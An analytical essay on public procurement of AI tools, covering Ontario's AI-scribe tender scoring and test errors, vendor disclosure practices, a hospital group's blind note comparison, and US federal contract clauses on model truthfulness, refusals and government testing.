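Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved vendors rather than a single winner. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from the list or choose an unapproved tool. Vendors first declared that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes, and the agency accepted their declarations. It then scored the vendors out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

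| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors | Points the average vendor missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 23 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 37 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| General security controls | 63 | 45 | 18 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Outside audit of security (SOC 2 Type 2) | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Accepting the agency's contract unchanged | 53 | 47 | 6 |
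| Clinical format | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| Interface, onboarding, training and pricing | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 125 |

Accuracy was worth 4% of the points and bias controls 2%. Presence in Ontario was worth 30%, based on seven questions about matters such as the vendor's headquarters, ownership, local partners and experience in the province. Accepting the agency's contract without changes was worth more than two and a half times as much as accuracy.

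No criterion had a minimum threshold. A vendor with zeros for accuracy, bias controls and everything to do with security could still have earned

530 − 20 − 10 − 93 = 407

points, which is 36 more than it needed. A vendor with no ties to Ontario was much worse off. Without the 159 points for local presence it could earn at most 371, so it needed a perfect score on everything else. In practice, a foreign company could probably pick up some of those points through a local partner or earlier work in the province.

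For a vendor with average scores, perfect notes would have raised the accuracy score from 12 to 20, a gain of 8 points. Full marks for local presence would have added almost 23, assuming a local office was worth the average of the seven questions, since the published criteria don't give its value separately. A clean outside security audit would have added up to 13. Opening an office or hiring an auditor is also more predictable than eliminating a model's errors.

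For the average approved vendor, even those 8 points made no difference. It had 405 points, 34 more than it needed, and would have passed with 393 if it had scored zero for accuracy. Extra points help only vendors near the pass mark, because all vendors above it get the same place on the list. Better accuracy might still win customers when clinics compare the approved tools, but that incentive would come from the clinics' criteria, not the tender.

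The tender gave accuracy less weight mainly to make room for support for local business and for legal and security requirements. Price, the interface, onboarding and training were together worth 28 points, and there were no points for the time that doctors saved, which doesn't fit the simple worry that buyers give up honesty for efficiency. Privacy and security were together worth 223 points, or 42%, so the auditor's complaint about low weights for security is fair only for particular documents, such as outside audits.

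The agency's scoring also had some merits. The single accuracy test was worth 20 points, while the tender's 51 scored requirements averaged about 10 points each. The clinical criterion also covered whether vendors monitor and improve the accuracy of their notes. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the agency's public page about the list, a tool must also warn the user if it fails to process part of a conversation. This is a modest honesty requirement, though it doesn't cover a symptom that the tool heard but left out of the note.

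The agency also bars vendors from training models on patient information, even with identifying details removed, unless the training solely benefits the clinician using the tool. Ontario's doctors can therefore influence future models through their purchases and complaints, but hardly at all through their notes.

### Errors in the test notes

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran the recordings through their tools offline and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from two health organizations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

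All 20 vendors the agency approved had submitted notes with errors. Twelve tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented something, such as a referral to therapy, an order for blood tests, or the statement that there were "no masses found". The last is especially dangerous because another doctor would read it as an exam result. Seventeen tools left out key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six left them out of both. The average approved vendor nevertheless earned 60% of the marks for accuracy.

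Two recordings are too few to estimate how often these tools make mistakes in practice, and one drug name that was hard to hear could explain all 12 drug errors. But the errors are harder to dismiss as bad luck because the design favored the vendors. Nobody watched them produce the notes, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and sent in the best result.

The agency relied on vendors' word for much else. Eleven of the 20 supplied no outside audit or certification of their security, and five supplied no threat and privacy assessments, although all declared that they had the necessary documents. The tender had let vendors give a date for supplying documents later. Supply Ontario still says that vendors had to have at least one recognized security certification, so a doctor consulting the list could easily believe that every approved vendor had provided one. Vescera (2026)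 reported in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that the website of one approved tool carried testimonials from doctors who may not exist.

The audit shows that Ontario gave vendors little reason to improve their notes, but not that any vendor trained a model differently as a result. The auditor had no comparison group, such as the same vendors bidding in a province that gave accuracy 30% of the score, and the errors might have been just as common there. A vendor that wanted the 8 extra points could also have rewritten its instructions to the model or added a checking step instead of changing how the model was trained.

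### Replies from the government and from doctors

CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors had occurred in testing and not in real use, that doctors make the final decisions, and that scribes save them about five hours a week. His point about testing is weak. The tests were the agency's main evidence of the tools' accuracy, and there is no obvious reason why a tool that invents a blood test in a simulated appointment wouldn't do so in a real one.

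Critics of the audit had a better argument, which was that the tools it tested were old. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and pointed out that better systems have appeared since. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe for doctors in Alberta, made the same objection in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026). They are right that the error counts are a poor guide to today's tools, because the tests predate the approved list, which took effect in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

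However, the age of the tools doesn't affect the criticism of the scoring. The list, which now has 29 vendors, runs until April 2028 with an option for another year. A vendor can replace the model behind its product many times in that period, which could make the product better or worse. Participants at a June 2026 meeting where Spence presented her findings sensibly concluded that buyers need to evaluate such tools regularly, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026).

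Falk and Li also argued that doctors are supposed to check the notes. OntarioMD's guidelines call for this, but the province didn't require the software to make doctors confirm that they had. Checking does catch some errors. A geriatrician told Glauser that his scribe had recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and a patient who had two drinks a week as not drinking, and that he corrected both immediately. But doctors have to remember the conversation to catch such errors, and their memory is less reliable at the end of a long day.

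If a buyer counts on doctors to catch every error, it has less reason to score accuracy, and the vendor has less reason to improve it. But a more accurate scribe should also save more of the hours Crawford mentioned, so even a province that wanted only efficiency would have had reason to give accuracy a weight of more than 4%.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who study health technology, argue that the press focused on the hallucinations when the agency's reliance on unverified vendor statements was more serious. This seems right as far as incentives are concerned, because giving points for an unverified statement rewards vendors for making it, whether or not it is true. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they control bias but didn't require test results. Raising the weight on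 bias from 2% to 20% would mainly have rewarded better descriptions.

### Higher weights or minimum scores

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy in future AI tenders and set minimum scores for them. The agency agreed to set minimum scores but rejected higher weights, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave these qualities enough weight.

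The minimum scores matter more than the weights. The pass mark was 70% of the points, so a vendor with full marks on everything else could score zero on any criterion weighted at 30% or less and still pass. Even if Supply Ontario had raised accuracy's weight from 4% to 25%, a vendor could have passed with a zero for accuracy. A demanding minimum score would make accuracy essential at any weight. A minimum of half marks would have been below the approved vendors' average score, while 15 out of 20 would have been above it. In its written reply, the agency said the minimums would emphasize security and privacy, but it didn't mention accuracy.

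Spence also recommended live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing, yearly outside security reports, and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario has put the yearly reports into its current contracts and says it will require bias test results in future AI tenders. It says only that it will "consider" live demonstrations and work with vendors to find out whether mandatory confirmation is feasible.

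Live demonstrations are practical even for a large program. Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health nationally, later offered to fund a year's use of a scribe for up to 10,000 clinicians. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, an outside advisory group set the vendor requirements and took part in testing and live demonstrations, which spared each province from repeating the work. A live test stops a vendor from choosing its best attempt, but the sample is still small because a demonstration usually covers only a few cases.

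### What vendors disclose when governments ask

Few public buyers have clinicians to grade notes from 20 tools, so many of them ask vendors to supply their own test results. The GovAI Coalition, whose more than 600 member organizations are mainly US state and local governments, created a standard form for this called the AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open questions on topics such as training data, testing and intended use, and the coalition publishes many of the answers.

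*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed FactSheets and about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning a 3.

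The vendors disclosed much less about how well their products worked. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Others gave figures such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a city can't interpret without knowing what the questions were, how hard they were and who judged the answers. None of the vendors reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products or repeat a test.

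Several vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits. One reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report. The open question made it easy to substitute efficiency for accuracy, because "performance" can mean either. A narrower question, such as what share of statements in 200 sample reports were false, would have prevented this. Some agency staff were content with the broader kind of answer. Kuehnert and colleagues quote one who didn't care about the programming and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?"

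Vendors kept quiet partly because they assumed that anything they wrote to a government could become public under records laws and reach their competitors. One called its methods "our edge". Many had also built their products on another company's model and couldn't describe its training data. Such vendors can still measure how often their own products are wrong, so their reliance on another company's model explains missing facts about training better than missing accuracy results.

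In theory, if buyers treated a blank answer as a bad result, vendors with good results would publish them to stand out. Those with fairly good results would then have to publish too, and eventually only those with the worst results would leave the answer blank. More than half of the FactSheets contained no results, which suggests that agencies don't treat blanks this way. Alternatively, many small vendors may never have run a proper test, which would mean they saw little need for one.

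Agencies often fall back on security certifications because an outside auditor has checked at least something. Kuehnert and colleagues note that no comparable certificates exist for a model's behavior, its bias or its suitability for a particular job. This helps explain why security takes up so much of a tender. An official can check whether a vendor has a security certificate, which also protects the official if something goes wrong, but has to design, run and grade a test to score accuracy.

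The 39 FactSheets came from vendors that wanted to join the coalition or sell to its members, so they are not a random sample. The answers were voluntary and often public, and vendors may disclose more in private to a city that is about to sign. Several interviewees saw the form mainly as a way to start a conversation, and one agency employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to hold the answer against it. If that is common, buyers that follow up eventually learn more than the forms show.

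### How US cities weigh cost, security and accuracy

Johnson and colleagues' interviews with staff in seven US cities help explain why a vendor can leave out its accuracy results without losing a sale. Cost was a central factor, and employees in several cities recalled giving up on an AI product because it was too expensive. Low prices also attracted them, and one official was enthusiastic about consumer tools after a pilot that cost his city $5.

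The staff who reviewed the technology mostly used their standard software criteria, such as security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. They rarely asked whether the product worked as claimed, because reviewers of ordinary software can usually assume that it was programmed correctly. Unlike a payroll program that has passed its tests, a chatbot may answer one question correctly and invent the answer to the next. The criteria that served cities well for decades therefore omit the most important quality, which is whether the product's answers are reliable.

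Some cities do insist on evidence. When one IT director asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, the vendor said it was "proprietary". Her city requires an AI review before a purchase, so she turned the product down. Reviewers in other cities couldn't block purchases, and many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Vendors there could learn that accuracy questions are a formality, even if the staff who asked them cared about the answers.

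Evidence is also scarce after the purchase. One city bought a gunshot detection system, but the vendor provided neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so the staff had to invent their own measures. Some employees welcomed this work as protection against selective reporting by vendors, while others thought it was the vendor's job. When neither side measures accuracy, the city can base its renewal decision only on complaints and cost.

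Johnson and colleagues held their interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, when only three of the seven cities had changed their purchasing procedures for AI. Cities have had more than two years since then to learn what to ask, but the later FactSheets suggest that asking better questions hasn't been enough.

### Turning a principle into a clause

A buyer can avoid vague answers by writing requirements that it can test. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose turning a principle, such as human control, into a requirement about how people and the system interact, and then into a tender clause. In their example, an official who handles cases must be able to override every AI recommendation, and the system must record both the recommendation and the official's decision.

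A clause can be a mandatory requirement, a scored criterion, or a condition that the buyer tests before accepting delivery. Acceptance tests are the most relevant to honesty. A hospital could refuse to pay until the tool had produced notes from 50 recorded appointments and hospital staff had checked them. This would cost less than testing every bidder, since the hospital would test only the winner. But a failure would be more awkward, because the hospital would already have turned the other bidders away.

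The scheme covers five areas, which don't include accuracy: explanations, human control, users' skills and workload, records of who decided what, and changes in the system's behavior over time. A vendor could meet most of these requirements with an override button, a log or a training course for staff, none of which affects how a developer trains its model. Rules about changes in behavior could have more influence. If a vendor needs the buyer's approval to update the model, it can't quietly make the kind of cost cut that Hart and colleagues' theory predicts.

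Abbasi and colleagues built their scheme from earlier literature and left testing it to later work. It is a useful guide to what a tender could contain, but it isn't evidence of what tenders actually contain or how vendors respond.

Ontario's AI Directive, which applies to ministries and provincial agencies, similarly calls for products that can describe their reasoning or their confidence, and for tests with a wide range of users. If a product reports its confidence, the buyer can test its calibration as well as its accuracy.

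The Auditor General of Ontario examined how a ministry had applied the directive when it bought a system that verifies people's identities from their faces. In a 2022 report, the vendor had described its test group of 214 people as too small, and the product did not show how it reached decisions. The directive stated the right principles, but the ministry did not make the purchase conditional on them and bought the system without resolving these problems.

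The Auditor General of Ontario reports that NHS England issued guidance in April 2025 directing hospitals and other NHS organizations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the British medicines regulator. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. These rules set a minimum threshold, and because they cover the whole health service, a vendor can't avoid them by bidding elsewhere in England's public system. However, Class I is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers largely certify such devices themselves, so registration doesn't fully solve the problem found in Ontario.

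### A hospital group that compared notes blind

McLeod Health, a nonprofit group of seven hospitals in North and South Carolina, tested its vendors much more thoroughly than Ontario did. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, Frost, Collier and colleagues describe how they chose a scribe there in 2024. They started with vendors listed by two market research services and excluded any that raised concerns about data security, finances or ability to serve a large organization, which left four.

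The hospital group wrote 15 scripts for common appointments in family medicine, cardiology and general surgery, and included difficult accents, interruptions and relatives who contradicted the patient. Three doctors acted out the appointments, with staff and hospital leaders playing the patients. Three of the four vendors sat in the front row, recorded the conversations and handed over their notes immediately, with no chance to edit them. The fourth worked from recordings.

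A panel of 25 people then ranked the notes without knowing which vendor produced them. The panel included clinicians and staff from billing, operations and patient satisfaction. A first choice earned 3 points, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1. Vendor 1 won with 57 points, Vendor 2 got 44 and Vendor 3 got 25, and the doctors on the panel ranked them in the same order. McLeod dropped the fourth vendor because of its price and contract terms.

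Vendor 1 still lost. The two leading vendors demonstrated how their tools worked with the hospitals' electronic records. Of the nearly 20 doctors who saw both demonstrations and voted, 90 percent preferred Vendor 2. The technical reviewers agreed, citing its more advanced technology and extra features, such as spoken commands, summaries of patients' charts and help with billing codes. The leadership had planned to try both tools side by side but canceled the trial because the doctors and technical reviewers both favored Vendor 2.

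McLeod therefore used the quality of the notes to choose finalists and then decided on other grounds. Vendor 1's 13-point lead did not affect the decision once both vendors had qualified. The test still gave vendors a stronger incentive to improve their notes than Ontario's did, because they had to beat a rival's notes to reach the final, which Vendor 3 failed to do. But a vendor that lost in the final would probably conclude that it needed better features rather than better notes.

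The choice may have been reasonable. If both tools wrote good notes, the one that fitted better into a doctor's day could easily have been more useful. The published results don't show whether both did, because a ranking shows which notes people preferred, not how many errors each contained. The panel judged readability and usefulness for billing as well as accuracy, so a fluent note with one invented finding might rank above a clumsy but correct one, particularly among panel members with no medical training.

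McLeod's 90-day pilot of Vendor 2 measured time, revenue and satisfaction, but didn't systematically check the notes against what people had said. Eighteen clinicians answered a survey afterward. Their median rating for accuracy was 7.5 out of 10, yet all 18 gave the highest possible score for whether they would recommend the tool to a colleague. With so few replies this is only suggestive, but it would fit with doctors valuing the saved time enough to put up with some errors.

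Frost and colleagues led or took part in the project they describe, and a hospital group is more likely to publish a selection that went well than one that failed. Few buyers would stage 15 mock appointments for an audience of 25, as McLeod did. McLeod is therefore best seen as an unusually careful buyer, which makes it more significant that it didn't choose the product with the best notes.

### How much a weight decides

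Ontario's tender and McLeod's selection show that a criterion's formal importance can differ greatly from its effect on the result. In a scored tender, that effect depends on both the criterion's weight and how much the bidders' marks on it vary. If every bidder has its headquarters in Toronto and long experience in the province, all of them may earn the full 159 points for local presence, and the 20 points for accuracy could decide who passes. Local presence is likely to be the deciding criterion if half the bidders are foreign.

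Approved vendors in Ontario averaged 47 out of 53 points for accepting the standard contract, so most must have scored about the same, and the criterion did little to separate them. They averaged 7 out of 20 for outside security audits, which probably means that some earned most of the points and others few or none. The audit criterion may therefore have mattered more than its 4% weight suggests. The same could be true of accuracy, but the published averages don't show how much individual scores varied. They also leave out the bidders that failed, so they don't show whether any failed because of bad notes.

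A criterion's weight also doesn't specify what the buyer measures. Ontario's evaluators judged accuracy and completeness together, so two vendors could earn the same 12 points even if one had invented a referral and the other had left out a patient's anxiety. McLeod's panel ranked overall quality. Neither buyer gave separate credit to a tool that marked a doubtful drug name for the doctor to check.

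These cases can't support a general figure for how much public buyers care about accuracy. Ontario's tender was a single purchase in a province that wanted to support local firms, and the seven US cities were mostly large. None of the studies covers purchases by commercial companies. In all the studies, buyers found it easier to check a price, a certificate or a feature than whether the output was true, even though their procedures were very different.

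In Ontario, the tender only determines which tools are on the list, and each practice then chooses from it. Canada Health Infoway's program let clinicians in most regions choose among pre-qualified vendors. A clinician who tries two approved scribes for a week will notice which is faster and needs less typing, but is much less likely to notice which leaves out more symptoms.

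## US federal contract terms on truthfulness, refusals and permitted uses

A contract term on truthfulness could influence developers more than a few points in a scoring table, because a vendor that breaks a contract can lose payment or the contract itself, while a vendor whose tool makes many errors may still win a tender like Ontario's. Since 2025, the US federal government has been adding truthfulness terms to its contracts for language models. It has also tried to limit when a model may refuse a request and to widen what agencies may use models for.

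### From purchasing policy to two principles

In April 2025 OMB issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which replaced the previous administration's rules for buying AI. Its priorities included American suppliers, privacy and control of government data. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which dealt with how models answer. It set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy.

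Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it doesn't slant its answers toward an ideology. A model can satisfy one principle and fail the other, for example by inventing court cases while favoring neither party. The neutrality principle allows partisan judgments that a user asks for or that are "readily accessible to the end user", so a developer could arguably comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it.

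OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, turned these principles into instructions for purchasing officials. The Energy Department explained the memo to its contracting officers in a May 2026 letter. A vendor that doesn't comply with the principles in a new contract can lose its eligibility, its payment or the contract itself. Officers should also add the principles to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest when they extend them. A vendor that wants an extension therefore has a reason to accept the terms, even if it won the contract before they existed.

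### The Energy Department's clause

The letter includes a clause for officers to copy into contracts. In it, the contractor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, such as curated data, tests on suitable benchmarks and safeguards against hallucination. Because the warranty covers only methods, a contractor could honor it while supplying a model that is often wrong. If the government reports repeated inaccuracies, the contractor must correct them at no extra cost. The corrections may include new settings, updated documentation or further training, which is usually the most expensive option.

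The clause also weakens the principle it is meant to enforce. The letter's definition of truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty, but the clause defines it as producing accurate outputs "with documented limitations". A vendor could meet that definition with a manual warning that the model is unreliable on recent regulations, even if the model's answers about them never express uncertainty. An official who hasn't read the manual would benefit far more from a model that declines to answer when it is uncertain than from that warning.

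The contractor tests its own model for political bias and gives the department a summary on request. One method is the prompt-pair test, which compares the model's responses to two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and one for an essay opposing them. The contractor must also check every year that the system still complies. Critics of self-assessment have a strong case, because the contractor runs the test, writes the summary and has an interest in the result. However, the clause refers to test suites that the government defines or approves, which would at least stop a contractor from choosing only easy questions.

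Other parts of the letter are stricter. It directs officers to set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in solicitations, which Ontario's tender lacked, and to have systems tested for accuracy before anyone relies on them. If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend features or record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which other agencies may consult. But the letter gives no figure for the accuracy thresholds, and the Energy Department exempts its management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run its national laboratories.

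### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can order from, so its terms affect far more purchases than one department's do. It published a first draft of its AI contract terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026 and a revised draft in June. GSA announced the final text on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that it can apply before completing formal rulemaking.

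The table compares the three versions. The June column is based on *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), and the last column is based on *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and uncertainty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers that acknowledge uncertainty | Contractor must "ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy, including in training |
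| Refusals | None based on the vendor's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No ban reported |
| Permitted uses | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Purposes defined in the contract or order | No return to the March wording reported |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks it can keep secret | The same, but it must reveal them if it penalizes a vendor for bias | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |

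The final clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature. It doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only inside its own business. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policies or terms of service. Small buyers, such as the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, rarely get contract terms that override the vendor's.

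### What "reasonable efforts" asks of a developer

The June draft set a requirement that no developer could meet, since all current language models sometimes make false statements. The final text specifies "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factually and to prioritize accuracy. Purchasing contracts rarely mention training, and this wording connects a government purchase to a developer's training more directly than anything in Ontario's tender.

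The practical effect may still be small. A developer that already trains its models to avoid hallucination can point to that work as its reasonable effort and change nothing. The requirement doesn't set a maximum error rate or a level of confidence below which a model should abstain. Its wording is also ambiguous. The phrase "must acknowledge uncertainty" comes after the reasonable-efforts qualifier, so a lawyer could argue either that the qualifier covers it or that the duty is absolute.

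Whether the duty applies to the company that trains the model depends on who handles the agency's data. The contractor is often a reseller, which must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but Will reports that the final text limits this to subcontractors that handle government data. If an agency buys a chatbot from a reseller and the model runs on the developer's own servers, the agency's questions pass through those servers and the clause applies to the developer. If the reseller instead downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own servers, the developer handles no government data and apparently has no duty under the clause.

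Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, wanted this limit. Its chief external affairs officer wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The limit makes sense for security, since a company that never holds an agency's data can't leak it, but it makes less sense for truthfulness, which depends heavily on how the developer trained the model, wherever the model runs.

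A vendor in breach also has reasons to avoid retraining. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the June draft gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA could terminate for cause. A company can rewrite a model's standing instructions in an afternoon, but retraining and testing a large model can take months, so a shorter deadline makes the vendor more likely to change the instructions instead.

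By early December 2026 the final clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, too short a time to have caused much of the behavior of any model then on sale. But the principles date from July 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could reflect what developers expected the government to ask for.

### Refusals and permitted uses

The March draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. For example, if an agency's security team made a lawful request for a fake phishing email to train staff, the system would have had to comply even if the vendor's policy forbade all phishing emails.

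The next sentence of the draft limited this ban considerably by providing that it did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) points out that the ban would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering. A vendor could have switched off a separate filter that blocks requests about phishing, or removed a line from the standing instructions, but the draft didn't require it to act if the model still refused because of its training.

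GSA therefore wrote its strongest demand about refusals so that vendors could meet it through product settings. This bears on whether procurement makes models less safe, because a filter removed for one agency stays in place for everyone else, while a change in training may affect every customer. The ban could still have influenced training indirectly, since a developer that wanted its model to be useful to agencies had a reason to train the next version to refuse less often.

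There is a reasonable case for such a ban. Agencies answer to Congress and the courts, while a private company's acceptable-use policy has no comparable public authority. An unexpected refusal could also delay urgent work, such as analyzing malicious code after an attack. But a lawful request can still be dangerous or badly judged, and the law on AI is far from settled. Vendors also use their policies to rule out tasks that their models can't yet do reliably.

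The March draft required vendors to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened safety guardrails or behavioral constraints "impacting lawful usage". GSA apparently wanted to know when protections weakened, even though it denied vendors the power to refuse lawful requests as a matter of policy.

GSA removed both the license and the ban in June. Pullin and colleagues, whose firm had earlier listed both terms among contractors' most serious practical concerns, report that the new license covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only commercially available features. Will's account of the changes between June and the final text does not mention either term returning. So in about three months, contractors persuaded GSA to withdraw the terms that conflicted most with their safety policies.

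Agencies can still discourage refusals indirectly. The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. An agency unhappy with a model's refusals could therefore stop using it without showing that the vendor broke a rule. But most customers can also switch to another vendor, and the clause gives the government no right to make the vendor change the model.

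### Secret tests and seven days' notice

GSA's right to run its own tests is the best answer to the objection that vendors assess themselves. Under the March draft, the government could test the system at any time, in the form its employees used, and did not have to show the vendor the questions. A vendor can't train its model on questions it has never seen, so secret tests may reward developers for improving honesty in general.

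Secrecy also makes it harder for vendors to learn from the results. If an agency tells a vendor only that its model scored 62 out of 100 for truthfulness, the vendor doesn't know whether the model invented facts, omitted them or sounded too certain. The March draft classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which vendors couldn't use to improve models. Read literally, this would have barred a vendor from training on the questions its model had failed, even if it received them. The June draft required the government to reveal its benchmarks if it penalized a vendor over a finding of bias. That seems fairer, though the vendor would then know some of the questions.

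How the government scores its tests matters as much as who runs them. An agency that counted only correct answers would reward guessing, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give, even if the contract required the model to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA's clause lets the government choose how to score the tests. It also allows the government to test models but doesn't require it to, and developers would have little reason to respond to tests that agencies seldom run.

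For now, contractors vouch for much of their own compliance. According to Wiley Rein's alert, a contractor can demonstrate compliance by passing the clause on to subcontractors, collecting attestations from them and documenting its checks on them. A reseller could therefore meet its paperwork requirements with a developer's statement that it made reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. Supply Ontario relied on similar statements about security.

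The final clause also requires vendors to report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially reduces truthfulness or performance, increases bias or weakens guardrails. This could prevent the hidden cost cuts that Hart and colleagues' theory predicts, because an agency that learns of a change can suspend the model or negotiate.

However, a vendor has to detect a decline before it can report one. If an update raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 2% to 3%, the vendor would need to check about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In the March and June drafts, the seven days ran from when the vendor identified the decline, so a vendor that tested very little would have had little to report. The vendor must also judge what counts as "material", and it has an interest in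 setting the threshold high.

The financial penalties are modest for a developer. If the government terminates an order for cause, the final text caps the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order that is at most $500,000, which is serious for a small reseller but trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The reseller would have to recover the money from the developer under a separate contract, if at all. Losing future federal sales would probably hurt a developer more.

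### The ban on training with government data

Developers can learn little about accuracy from agencies' everyday use, even if the government cares about it. The March draft barred contractors and the companies behind them from using government data, including officials' prompts and the answers they received, to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe a revised June draft that applied to the whole supply chain, including developers that had no contract with the government. Pullin and colleagues confirm that the revised draft kept the training ban.

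Besides limiting training, the restrictions barred contractors from using government data to inform their marketing, sales, strategy or other business decisions. The final text adds a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. For example, a sudden rise in an agency's questions about one country's ports could be protected information. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that she welcomed the result as a clearer line between protecting sensitive information and weakening the product.

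Officials could still influence models by complaining, as business customers can. The March draft required contractors to set up channels for performance feedback and improvement requests. It did not bar them from using this feedback to improve a system unless the feedback contained government data and confidential information. Developers can learn much less from such complaints than from thousands of rated conversations.

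The March draft also reserved custom models for the government's exclusive use and required contractors to delete them when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise. If an agency paid for a version that abstained more reliably, the developer couldn't have given that version to a hospital. Its engineers would have learned from the work, but the draft barred them from reusing it or otherwise benefiting from it without permission.

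These rules protect privacy and security but, like the standard terms for business customers, they give federal users less influence on training than consumers who share their chats have.

### Objections from contractors and civil-liberties groups

Contractors objected most to responsibility for things they couldn't control. The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in the June draft but called the draft's obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable and wanted the requirements phased in (PSC, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections, which included the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely.

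After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA removed most references to the unbiased AI principles from its final text, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Tillipman welcomed the changes with a "Hallelujah" and thought they showed how unworkable the requirement had been, technically and contractually. But much of the requirement remains in the executive order and M-26-04, which still bind agencies, and the final clause lets agencies ask contractors for documents and test methods related to the principles.

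Civil-liberties groups were concerned about who would decide what counts as ideological. The final clause allows the government to test for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants models to be tested for bias but worries that the phrase could let officials reject any content they choose to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version a significant improvement, with less room for political misuse, but he warned that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

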